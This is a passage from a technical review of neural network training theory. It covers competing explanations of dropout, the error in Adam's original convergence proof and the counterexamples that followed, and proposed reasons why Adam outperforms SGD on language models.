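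The formula also helps explain a puzzling result. Warde-Farley and colleagues built a variant that used the same random masks as dropout. Dropout trains each thinned network to be right by itself, but the variant adjusted each one to improve the average prediction of all of them. The variant did little better than plain SGD, and they concluded that noise alone does not produce dropout's benefit. In linear regression, at least, the average prediction is the same as the ordinary one, so its error contains no variance term and the penalty disappears.

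### What carries over to deep networks

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) extended the result to logistic regression, which predicts the probability s of a yes-or-no outcome. The penalty is only approximate in this case, and each example's contribution is multiplied by s(1 − s), which is small when the prediction is confident. A feature that is usually zero can therefore have a large weight while adding little to the penalty, if the model is confident whenever the feature appears.

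This implies that dropout should beat an ordinary weight penalty when the useful features are rare. Wager and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 50 useful features, each present 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones. On test cases where a useful feature was present, dropout classified 73% correctly and the ordinary penalty 66%. They had designed the data to suit dropout, but dropout could still have done worse than the penalty.

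For logistic regression, the dropout penalty is never negative and does not depend on the correct answers. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, showed that neither is true of networks with hidden layers. In one example, a small network has two inputs, two hidden units and all its weights equal to 1. Given the inputs 1 and −1, it outputs 0, so if the target is 8, the squared error is 64. Dropout sometimes removes the negative input and keeps the positive one, which lowers the average squared error to 54. The penalty is therefore −10, which means that dropout favors these weights.

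Some properties of dropout in linear regression also hold in deep networks. For example, changing an input's units does not affect which solutions dropout favors, but it does affect which ones an ordinary weight penalty favors. For networks with one hidden layer, *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) lists several settings in which theorists have worked out the penalty that dropout imposes.

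A penalty also cannot fully explain dropout, because it describes only dropout's average effect. Training uses one random mask at a time, which makes the steps noisy. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated the two effects by averaging the gradient over several masks at each step, which reduces the noise but leaves the penalty unchanged. Language models trained this way did clearly worse on new text, and adding the noise back restored their performance.

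Wei and colleagues then tried to do without dropout altogether. They derived an approximate penalty for deep networks, in which each unit contributes

hⱼ² × cⱼ

where hⱼ is the unit's output and cⱼ measures how sharply the loss curves as that output changes. For linear regression this reduces to the earlier penalty, up to a constant. They also derived a formula for the noise. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 888,000 words and punctuation marks, they compared the models by perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is hesitating between, so lower is better. An ordinary weight penalty reached 112.0, their penalty alone 84.5, dropout 73.8, and their penalty and noise together 73.0.

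This is a strong test because the two formulas could easily have failed to replace dropout. The noise mattered less with more data: on a collection of 103 million words, averaging over four masks to reduce the noise did no harm, and the penalty formula alone came within 0.8 of dropout's perplexity of 23.4. The penalty account is confirmed for linear regression, where it is a theorem. It is narrowed for deep networks, because the penalty has a different form there and explains only part of the benefit on small datasets.

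### Do units stop relying on partners?

Helmbold and Long also found a case in which dropout seems to create co-adaptation. The task is to output 0 when all the inputs are 0 and 1 when they are all 1, which a network can do with only positive weights. Yet they proved that, with more than 18 inputs and enough hidden units, every network that is optimal under dropout has at least one negative weight.

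The negative weights make the output steadier when inputs go missing. In the network Helmbold and Long constructed for their proof, each hidden unit responds only if its own input is present and all the earlier ones are absent. Exactly one unit in each group therefore responds unless all the inputs are missing. Helmbold and Long call this "arguably" co-adaptation, since the units have to divide the work precisely. Wager and colleagues say something similar in a footnote, that dropout favours rare features that are co-adapted with others in a way that allows confident predictions.

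Srivastava and colleagues expected the units in a layer to learn different things, and argued that making many copies of each unit would be a poor way to cope with dropout. But in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) found that dropout makes the incoming weights of hidden units line up in a few directions, which suggests that many units respond to much the same thing. They also found that dropout leads to flatter minima, and offered both findings as reasons why dropout improves results on new data.

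Dropout therefore discourages some ways for units to work together and encourages others. The original explanation does not specify which of these count as co-adaptation, and the evidence was judged by eye, so the explanation is too vague to test. A more precise version, that dropout penalizes large weights that cancel each other, is correct for linear regression.

### Dropout as Bayesian inference

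Bayesian inference gives every possible setting of the weights a probability given the data, rather than choosing a single setting. It then averages the settings' predictions, weighted by probability. If plausible settings give different predictions for an input, the prediction is uncertain. The distribution over settings, called the posterior, is too complicated to compute for a neural network, so researchers approximate it with a simpler one.

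Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, in which a simpler distribution is fitted to the posterior. Their simpler distribution is the one dropout produces by setting random units to zero while the weights stay fixed. They showed that, after some approximations, fitting it to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of unknown functions, gives the usual dropout loss with weight decay. An appendix to the paper offers this as an explanation of why dropout avoids overfitting.

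The reinterpretation came with a method, now called Monte Carlo dropout, that leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance, plus a constant for noise in the data, measures the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani tried this on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii, using a network to predict values far beyond its training data. An ordinary dropout network gave an absurd value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, the same network's prediction was still absurd, but it came with a wide margin of error. They also reported more accurate predictions than rival Bayesian approximations, and uncertainty estimates that fit the data better.

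A mistake in the Bayesian explanation of dropout could do harm. Gal and Ghahramani suggested passing uncertain cases to a human, and a hospital that did so would need the uncertainty to mean what the theory implies. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) describes MC dropout as mainstream in medical imaging. By contrast, someone who uses batch normalization to speed up training still gets the speedup if its explanation is wrong.

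Srivastava and colleagues gave grounds for caution from the start. They noted that a Bayesian neural network gives more weight to models that fit the data better, while dropout weights all its thinned networks equally. On a small genetic dataset, they scored each method by how close its predicted probabilities were to the true ones. The Bayesian neural network scored 623 bits, dropout 567 and an ordinary neural network 440.

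*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Ian Osband objected in 2016 that Monte Carlo dropout cannot capture every type of uncertainty. For example, it can fail in a linear regression with one feature, where the target is always exactly twice the feature's value. With p = ½, the dropout loss is proportional to (2 − w)² + w², which is smallest at w = 1. For an input of 3, the random predictions are then 0 and 6, each half of the time, so the mean and standard deviation are both 3. They would be the same after ten examples or ten million, whereas a Bayesian who had seen ten million would be practically certain that the answer is 6.

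Real networks have many units, and their errors need not be this large. But the example shows that the spread can reflect the chosen dropout rate rather than a lack of data.

Le Folgoc and colleagues call dropout "essentially non-Bayesian" and make several related objections. They fitted a model with ten weights to artificial data, so dropout could produce only 1,024 (2¹⁰) settings of the weights. The true setting was not among them and therefore had a probability of zero. By itself, this is a weak objection, because any finite collection of models has the same defect, including an ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks. Their point about where the settings lie is more serious. Once training has fixed one set of weights, dropout produces all the other settings by changing some of those weights to zero. The data have no separate influence on the spread of these settings, which depends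 on the dropout rate, and users typically choose that rate for accuracy.

Gal and Ghahramani claimed only an approximation, though, and their experimental results do not depend on how good it is. One could also fit the dropout rate to the data, which would push p towards 1 and the spread towards zero in the example with one feature. The method also saves computation, because it works with networks that people have already trained.

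*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* notes that Monte Carlo dropout remains very popular, although several papers have found other methods that perform better. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) still cites Gal and Ghahramani as having shown that dropout approximates the Bayesian prediction. It uses a dropout rate of 12.5%, chosen from a range of rates because it gave the highest accuracy in combination with the weight decay setting. Choosing the rate this way is reasonable for getting good classifications, but it doesn't ensure that the spread of the predictions is the right size.

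The Bayesian explanation of dropout has held up only in part. Dropout is formally connected to approximate Bayesian inference, and the spread of predictions across different dropout masks may be a useful warning sign, but the theory does not guarantee that this spread measures the model's uncertainty. Anyone who relies on it needs to check, on data like their own, that errors are larger where the spread is larger.

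### Underfitting and single-pass training

All these accounts are based on the assumption that dropout helps by reducing overfitting. If so, its benefit should depend on the amount of data. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on training sets of 100 to 50,000 digits. Dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 digits, because the network could memorize so few examples despite the noise from dropout. With more data the benefit grew, then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem.

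Large language models are an extreme case. According to *No Train No Gain* (2023), even the largest are typically trained on each piece of text only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorize it. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) compared models of up to 1.4 billion weights trained in this way with and without dropout. The models without it predicted new text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Developers had already been reducing dropout. The rate was 50% in 2012 and 10% in well-known language models of 2019, and the developers of LLaMA reported no dropout in 2023.

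These results support the overfitting account. Where there is little overfitting to prevent, dropout's noise is mostly a cost.

In 2023, Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported that dropout can reduce underfitting, the failure to learn even the training data well, if it is used only early in training. Preventing memorization cannot explain this effect. Liu, Bauer and Manning describe this work, but their own language models did worse with dropout during only the first 35% of training than with none, so early dropout may help only some kinds of network. The overfitting explanation is confirmed where training repeats a limited set of data, but it does not account for everything dropout does. *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (2025) still calls the theory of how and why dropout works incomplete.

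## Was the proof that Adam converges right, and did it matter?

Adam is the standard method for training neural networks, including large language models. Its inventors published it in 2014 with a proof that it converges on convex problems. Four years later, three Google researchers showed that the proof contained an error and that the theorem was false. Developers kept using Adam, and theorists have argued since then about what the failure means.

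### The update rule

Plain SGD applies the same learning rate to every weight. Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients. Let gₜ be the gradient for one weight at step t. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep a running average of the gradient and another of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

The weight then moves by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

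where ηₜ is the learning rate and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them early in training by setting m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ).

The numbers β₁ and β₂ control how quickly Adam discounts old gradients. At the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand or so. If all of a weight's gradients became 100 times larger, m and √v would both grow by that factor and the step would stay the same. The learning rate therefore sets a rough limit on how far any weight can move in one step.

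Kingma and Ba's experiments showed that Adam worked. It trained a network with two hidden layers faster than the other methods they tested. On a convolutional network for images, it was only slightly better than SGD with momentum, which also averages gradients over time.

### Regret and the original claim

The proof uses the setting of online learning. At each step the algorithm chooses weights θₜ, and only then finds out the loss function fₜ, which one can think of as the loss on the next batch. Its regret after T steps is its total loss minus that of the best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight:

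R(T) = Σₜ fₜ(θₜ) − min_θ Σₜ fₜ(θ)

If the average regret, R(T)/T, goes to zero, the algorithm eventually does as well on average as those fixed weights.

Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's regret over T steps grows no faster than √T, so its average per step shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. They assumed that the loss at every step is convex, that the gradients and the distances between the weights at different steps are bounded, that the learning rate falls like 1/√t, and that β₁ decays towards zero. They acknowledged that the analysis does not cover non-convex problems such as neural networks.

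The Adam paper also concluded that its experiments confirmed the analysis for convex problems. The theorem covers every sequence of convex functions that meets its conditions, but the convex experiments tested only simple classifiers on two datasets. Good results on those problems could not reveal that the theorem fails on others.

### The faulty step

For each weight, the proof has to limit a sum of terms of the form

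(θₜ − θ*)² × (√v̂ₜ/ηₜ − √v̂ₜ₋₁/ηₜ₋₁)

where θ* is the best fixed value. Kingma and Ba replaced the squared distance in every term by its largest possible value, D². Most of the sum then cancels, because each bracket subtracts what the previous one added. What remains grows like √T, as required.

That replacement is valid only if the bracket is never negative. Multiplying a negative number by a larger positive number makes the result smaller, so the new sum might no longer be an upper limit. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, which first appeared in 2018, pointed out that the bracket can be negative. Suppose β₂ is 0.999 and a weight's gradient is zero at step 10,000. Then √v̂ falls by about 0.05%, while the learning rate falls by only 0.005%, so the ratio of √v̂ to the learning rate falls.

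The proof assumed that the diagonal matrix formed by the brackets for all the weights is positive semidefinite, meaning that none of its diagonal entries is negative. This means assuming that the effective learning rate, η/√v̂, never rises. That is true of SGD with a shrinking learning rate and of AdaGrad, an older method that divides the learning rate by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. In Adam, the effect of a large gradient on v̂ fades over time, so the effective learning rate can rise again.

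### A counterexample by hand

A theorem can be true even if its proof is faulty, so Reddi and colleagues also looked for problems on which Adam fails. The simplest kind has a single weight, x, which must stay between −1 and 1, and any step that would take it past either limit stops at that limit. Each loss is x multiplied by a slope, and the slopes repeat in the order 2 + d, −1, −1, where d is a small positive number. The three losses in a cycle add up to d times x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1.

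Now take Adam with no memory, so that β₁ and β₂ are both zero, and ignore ε. Then m is the current slope and √v is its size. Dividing one by the other leaves only the sign, and Adam moves by the same distance however steep the slope is. With d = 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at zero, one cycle goes as follows:

| Slope | x after a step of Adam without memory | x after a step of gradient descent |
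|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| −1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

Gradient descent moves slowly towards −1. Adam takes one step in the right direction and two in the wrong one, so it moves a full step towards 1 in every cycle. It then stays within a step of 1, the worst point in the interval. The loss over a cycle is about d at 1 and −d at −1, so regret rises by about 2d every three steps. As the learning rate shrinks, the average regret tends to 2d/3, which is one third here.

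Reddi and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a version of Adam with very little memory. For longer memories, they used a steep slope of C once every C steps, with slopes of −1 in between. For any fixed β₁ below √β₂, which includes the default settings, Adam fails on this problem if C is large enough. It still fails when the slopes come in random order.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, July 2026) proved that the three repeating slopes are enough for every fixed choice of β₁ and β₂. The proof starts with d = 0. After many cycles, m settles into a repeating pattern of one positive and two negative values that add up to zero. But v is largest just after the steep slope, so Adam divides the positive value by a larger number than it does the negative ones. The net movement is therefore towards 1, and a small enough positive d does not reverse it.

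The same example works for AdamW, the version with weight decay used to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, and for Muon, a newer method for weight matrices. With only one weight, Muon uses only the sign of m.

However, the failure can be extremely small. At Adam's default settings, Heilman and Mohanty's formulas imply that d must be less than about 0.00005, which makes the average regret at most about 0.000035. With d = 0.5, Adam doesn't fail at the default settings, because the values of m settle at about 0.29, 0.16 and 0.05, all positive, so every step moves x towards −1.

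### Repairing the guarantee

Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant called AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far instead of the current one, so the effective learning rate cannot rise. In their experiments, AMSGrad did better than Adam on a simple digit classifier and a small image network. They also gave a proof that AMSGrad's average regret goes to zero.

That proof had an error too. Tran and Le (2019) explain in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* that it lets β₁ change from step to step but then replaces each value with the largest one, which again enlarges a factor in a sum whose terms can be negative. Tran and Le calculated the first two differences in squared distance for one of Reddi and colleagues' examples and got about 0.0013 and −0.0009. Adam's original proof and those in three other papers had the same flaw.

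This time the theorem held almost as stated, with only a constant factor missing from its bound. Tran and Le posted new proofs on 7 April 2019, and Reddi and colleagues published their own corrected proof twelve days later.

Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite Adam's weaker guarantees. They list the settings for BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, all of which fall in the range covered by the 2018 counterexamples. The false theorem is also still repeated. *Neural Taylor Approximations* restated it as proved in 2016, two years before the counterexamples, but the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) still give Adam's regret as growing like √T.

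### Which comes first, the problem or the settings?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, offered a way to reconcile the counterexamples with Adam's success. Reddi and colleagues choose β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem to defeat them. Practitioners start with a problem and then tune the settings. These correspond to two different statements:

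- For every choice of settings, there exists a problem on which Adam fails.
- For every problem, there exists a choice of settings with which Adam succeeds.

Both can be true, as with gradient descent on a parabola. Whatever the learning rate, gradient descent will diverge on some parabola that is curved sharply enough, but any given parabola has a learning rate small enough to work. People don't treat the possibility of divergence as a reason to give up gradient descent.

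The three-slope example behaves the same way. With d fixed at 0.5, Adam fails without memory and succeeds at its default settings. The defaults fail only if d is much smaller, which makes it a different problem, and Adam would solve that one with a β₂ even closer to 1.

Reddi and colleagues had noticed that Adam's settings might need to depend on the problem. They worried that this would mean tuning the settings separately for every weight, which would defeat the purpose of a method that adapts by itself. Zhang and colleagues proved that one pair of settings for all the weights is enough.

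Their theorem applies to non-convex losses and doesn't assume that the gradients are bounded. It holds for a fixed number of batches, n, and fixed limits on how fast the gradients change and how much they differ between batches. If β₂ is close enough to 1 and β₁ is below √β₂, Adam reaches a neighbourhood of the critical points (where the gradient of the full loss is zero). The March 2026 version of *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this neighbourhood shrinks as β₂ approaches 1. Adam gets arbitrarily close to critical points if every batch's gradient is zero wherever the full gradient is, as can happen in a network large enough to fit all its data.

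The 2026 theorem allows a gap between β₂ and 1 of roughly a constant divided by n⁵, where n is the number of batches. Doubling n makes the permitted gap about 32 times smaller, and with 1,000 batches n⁵ is a million billion. A typical language-model setting of 0.95 is very unlikely to meet that condition. Zhang and colleagues describe the threshold as sufficient and do not claim that it is tight, so the theorem does not explain most real training runs.

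The prediction about how the threshold changes with batch size has held up better. Smaller batches mean more batches per pass through the data, so training with them should need a larger β₂. Later experiments on language models found this pattern. For a model with 1.2 billion weights, the best β₂ was 0.999 with a batch size of 64 and 0.95 with a batch size of 2,048. This pattern is useful for choosing β₂, which the 2018 counterexamples were not, but it does not verify the exact formula.

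Other proofs reach similar conclusions under different assumptions. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020), for example, assumes bounded gradients. Zhang and colleagues object that this assumption rules out one kind of divergence in advance, and that the resulting bound grows like 1/ε, which is 100 million at the default ε.

They also claim a matching negative result. For a fixed number of batches and a small β₂, they construct a loss on which Adam's weights diverge to infinity. Heilman and Mohanty object that the functions in the construction are discontinuous except at one value of a parameter, and that the proof covers only that value. One of its conditions also seems to require β₁ to be less than √(1 − β₂). At the default β₂ of 0.999, that would restrict β₁ to less than about 0.03, far below the usual 0.9. Heilman and Mohanty consider the problems fixable and suggest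 a different example. Their objections do not affect the convergence theorem.

The bad region looks much less harmful on real data. Zhang and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small images. When both settings were small, the training loss was only about 1.4 times as high as in the good region.

### What the guarantee could have explained

The 2018 counterexamples refute Kingma and Ba's theorem, because they meet its conditions and contradict its conclusion. They do not refute an explanation of Adam's success on neural networks, because Kingma and Ba never said that the theorem applied there. The evidence that Adam works came from training networks, and the counterexamples did not weaken it.

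Even a correct theorem would have explained little about Adam's performance on neural networks. AdaGrad has the convergence guarantee that Adam lacks, yet in Kingma and Ba's own experiment it trained a convolutional network much more slowly than Adam. The guarantee is therefore not sufficient for good performance on networks, nor is it necessary, since Adam has performed well without it.

The error mattered more to theorists. It led to AMSGrad and several other variants, and eventually to theorems about non-convex losses that give some guidance on choosing β₂. These theorems show developers that suitable settings exist. But a critical point need not be a good solution, and the convergence rate Zhang and colleagues prove for Adam is only comparable to SGD's under the same condition, so it gives no reason to prefer Adam. In *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), a summary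 of his doctoral thesis, Zhang still calls Adam's foundation "surprisingly fragile" and treats Adam's advantage over SGD on language models as a separate question.

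## Why does Adam beat plain gradient descent on language models?

SGD usually does much worse than Adam on language models. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) compared seven methods by training Transformers with 160 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). After 582 tuning runs across the seven methods, Adam reached a perplexity of 21.86 on new text and SGD with momentum reached 53.62, where lower is better. Theorems about Adam's convergence do not explain this gap. Researchers have proposed a series of other mechanisms, but have tested most of them on networks that SGD and Adam can both train.

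### The case against Adam in 2017

At first, the puzzle was why people used Adam at all. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) argued that adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, find solutions that do worse on new data than those found by plain gradient descent.

They constructed a problem to show how this could happen. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1, and most of the training examples are positive. The first feature equals the label, the next two always equal 1, and every other feature appears in only one example, so it is useless for new data. AdaGrad and Adam give the first three features the same weight, τ. The score of a new example is therefore τ(y + 1 + 1), which is 3τ for a positive example and τ for a negative one. Both scores are above zero, so the classifier labels every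 new example positive. SGD makes no errors on the same problem.

Wilson and colleagues got a test error of 7.65% on CIFAR-10 with SGD and 9.60% with the best adaptive method. SGD also did best on three language tasks, though sometimes narrowly. One parser scored 91.24 with SGD and 91.11 with Adam. They concluded that adaptive methods "are not advantageous for machine learning" and wondered why Adam was so popular.

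The 2017 language tasks used LSTMs, an older type of network, trained with 50 to 200 passes through small datasets. Today's language models are typically trained with a single pass through the data, so overfitting is rarely a problem, which means faster training also gives better results on new text. The 2017 claim held for the networks Wilson and colleagues tested, but not for the language models that came later.

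### Heavy-tailed noise

In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019), Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues attributed Adam's advantage to the noise in the gradients. They measured this noise as the distance between each batch's gradient and the full gradient, using two untrained networks. In ResNet-50, an image network on which SGD beats Adam, the distances were fairly similar. In BERT, a language Transformer on which Adam beats SGD, the distribution was heavy-tailed, meaning that some distances were far larger than the rest.

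A single extreme batch can send SGD far in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the gradient noise has infinite variance, SGD with a fixed learning rate fails even on the parabola x²/2, where its average squared gradient is infinite. Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, restores convergence. Adam also limits the size of its steps, so it should work better than SGD under this noise.

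The theorems are about noise in general, and the evidence that noise causes the gap between Adam and SGD was a correlation across two networks that also differ in their data and design. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that clipping made SGD faster but did not close the gap.

If noise explains Adam's advantage, the advantage should shrink as batches grow, because larger batches average out the noise, and it should disappear in full-batch training. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (Kunstner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two image tasks and three language tasks, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. In full-batch training, the gap between Adam and gradient descent was as large as with smaller batches or larger, especially on the language tasks.

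Full-batch runs take far fewer steps, which might have distorted the comparison, so Kunstner and colleagues also compared the methods after similar numbers of steps. The gap still grew with batch size. The trend also held when they turned off dropout, the other source of randomness.

These results refute the theory that heavy-tailed noise is the main cause of the gap. Heavy tails may still help describe how training behaves with small batches, a weaker claim that Kunstner and colleagues do not dispute.

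### Sign descent

Without its running averages of past gradients, Adam becomes sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. Kunstner and colleagues compared sign descent with normalized gradient descent, which keeps the gradient's direction but fixes the length of the step. With small batches, sign descent could be worse than SGD. In full-batch training with momentum, it closed most of the gap between gradient descent and Adam, and beat Adam on some tasks. Normalized gradient descent helped less.

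This suggests that the direction of Adam's steps matters more than their length. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, tested the idea in large-batch training by taking the direction of each step from one method and its length from the other. Adam's direction with SGD's length worked about as well as Adam, while the reverse worked about as badly as SGD.

Sign descent is still not quite as good as Adam. In Orvieto and Gower's experiments, sign descent with momentum reached a perplexity of 23.23, which they describe as closing 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam. The share falls to 88% if the baseline is SGD with each weight's step clipped separately, which reached 33.40. Adam matched sign descent with three-quarters of the training budget.

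Orvieto and Gower looked for what makes up this difference. They found that Adam works about as well as it can when its memory settings, β₁ and β₂, are equal. In that case, leaving aside minor corrections, each weight's step has the size and sign of

η sign(m) / √(1 + σ²/m²)

and Adam subtracts it from the weight. Here m is the running average of the gradient, as before, and σ² is an estimate of the gradient's variance. If σ is zero, the weight moves by the full η. If σ is as large as m, it moves by 71% of η, and if σ is three times as large, by 32%. Adam is therefore a form of sign descent that takes shorter steps where the gradient is noisy.

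This reinterpretation is exact for equal settings. Orvieto and Gower also tested whether the variance estimate matters by adding a fixed constant to the denominator of sign descent instead. This gave little or no improvement, which supports their account of what Adam adds. But they concede that the account doesn't explain why Adam should combine the mean and variance this way. It also doesn't explain why sign descent works so well on language.

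### Rare words

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) proposed that Adam does better because rare words make up a large share of text. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the kth most common word is proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed this law exactly, each word outside the top 1,000 would appear less than once in 11,000 words, but together those words would make up about a third of all text.

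A two-word version of their toy problem shows why this slows down gradient descent. Suppose a common word makes up 99% of the text and a rare word 1%. Each word has one weight, w₁ or w₂, whose best value is zero, and the average loss is

L = 0.99 × ½w₁² + 0.01 × ½w₂²

Both weights start at 1, and their gradients are 0.99w₁ and 0.01w₂. Gradient descent uses a learning rate of 1, and sign descent moves each weight by 0.1 per step until it reaches zero.

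| Steps | Gradient descent, common word | Gradient descent, rare word | Sign descent, either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 10 | about 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100 | about 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

Gradient descent brings the common word's weight down to 0.01 in one step but needs 459 steps to do the same for the rare word. A higher learning rate doesn't help much, because the common word's weight diverges above about 2.02, and even at 2 the rare word needs 228 steps. Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so the factor of 0.01 has no effect and either word takes ten steps. In general, sign descent has to shrink its steps later to settle at a minimum, but its early progress doesn't depend on how common a word is.

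Slow progress on rare words matters because real text has many of them, and their losses add up. If there were only two words, the rare one would account for too little of the loss to matter much. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model and found that SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all words.

They then created the same imbalance in image data. They started with ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and putting a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent and Adam both brought the training loss to zero on the original digits. On the new dataset, Adam made progress on the rare classes, which contained half of the images, but gradient descent made almost none. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved stochastic gradient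 descent.

This is good evidence, because Kunstner and colleagues changed the proposed cause directly and either result could have gone the other way. It also shows that imbalance can cause a gap between Adam and gradient descent without text or a Transformer. But imbalance is not always enough, because gradient descent also learns rare classes quickly if the examples have almost nothing in common. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

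### Differences between blocks of weights

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, looked for the cause in the network's design. Convolutional networks, which process images, repeat similar layers, whereas a Transformer combines blocks of weights that do different jobs, such as representing words or deciding which earlier words to use. Zhang and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss varies much more from block to block in Transformers than in convolutional networks. A single learning rate that suits one block may therefore be far too small for another.

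The eigenvalues of the whole network's Hessian had similar distributions in convolutional networks and transformers, so the difference lies in how the eigenvalues are spread among the blocks. Zhang and colleagues measured the average distance between the blocks' eigenvalue distributions before training and proposed using it to predict whether SGD would do badly. It was about 0.1 for two convolutional networks, 53 for BERT and 83 for GPT-2.

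Comparing convolutional networks with Transformers could not show that block differences cause SGD to do worse than Adam, so the researchers also tested other networks. MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, scored 35 on their measure of block differences, and SGD did worse than Adam on it. When they rescaled the layers of a simple digit classifier to make its blocks more different, SGD fell further behind. A pretrained GPT-2 model scored only 19, and in further training SGD reached a similar loss to Adam, though more slowly.

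The rare-word and block explanations are largely compatible. In both, plain gradient descent does poorly because it uses a single learning rate for weights that need very different ones. The two-word example fits either explanation, since the curvatures for its two weights are 0.99 and 0.01. Kunstner and colleagues also showed that imbalanced classes can produce unequal curvature during training.

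Results on other optimizers fit both explanations. In *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024) found that Adam and three alternatives performed about equally well, and only SGD fell behind. According to Srećković and colleagues, Zhao's team also closed most of SGD's gap by adapting step sizes only in the normalization layers and the final layer. The final layer has separate weights for each word, so rare words should matter most there. The importance of the normalization layers fits the block explanation better.

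The two explanations conflict over image Transformers trained on balanced classes. If imbalance is the main cause, Adam should have little advantage on these models, and Kunstner and colleagues found that it had little. Zhang and colleagues measured larger differences between blocks in an image Transformer than in any other network they tested, and found that SGD did significantly worse than Adam on it. Each group got the result its explanation predicts, so resolving the disagreement would require a test with the same network, data and tuning.

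### The gap at small batch sizes

Srećković and colleagues looked for settings in which SGD works well on language models. They trained a Transformer with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate and momentum for both methods. The perplexities on new text were:

| Batch size | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

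In longer runs with batches of 8 or 16, SGD did better than Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion weights. This may be partly because Adam's β₂ was kept at 0.95, which is low for such small batches. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule by which a β₂ of 0.95 at a batch size of 512 corresponds to about 0.9992 at a batch size of 8.

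Marek and colleagues trained models with batches as small as a single sequence. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, SGD without momentum at that batch size matched AdamW at a batch size of 512. However, they had not tuned AdamW on that model, and Adam with single-sequence batches did better than either. On a model with 124 million weights, where they tuned every method's learning rate, SGD was slightly worse than Adam. There is therefore stronger evidence that small batches nearly close the gap than that they let SGD overtake Adam.

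These results are further evidence against the noise explanation, since small batches are noisier yet reduce Adam's advantage. They also limit the other two explanations. Text has the same mix of rare and common words at any batch size, but SGD had no special difficulty with rare words in batches of 64. The block measure is computed on the network before training and doesn't depend on batch size either.

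Both explanations can still fit the results, because gradient descent in the two-word example keeps making progress, but slowly. With a fixed amount of text, a run with batches of 64 takes 16 times as many steps as one with batches of 1,024. SGD's best learning rate was 0.5 at both batch sizes, so with small batches the rare words had many more steps of similar scale in which to catch up. In separate runs with large batches, SGD also caught up if it trained for long enough.

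Srećković and colleagues use a theorem about sign descent to suggest why Adam can manage with fewer steps. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 0.1 and the noise from a single example has a standard deviation of 1. With one example per batch, the sign is right only 54% of the time, so the steps mostly cancel and the average movement is 8% of a full step. With 100 examples, the sign is right 84% of the time and the average movement is 68% of a full step. SGD's average movement is 0.1 times the learning rate in both cases. Larger batches therefore make sign descent faster per step, up to a limit, but do little for SGD.

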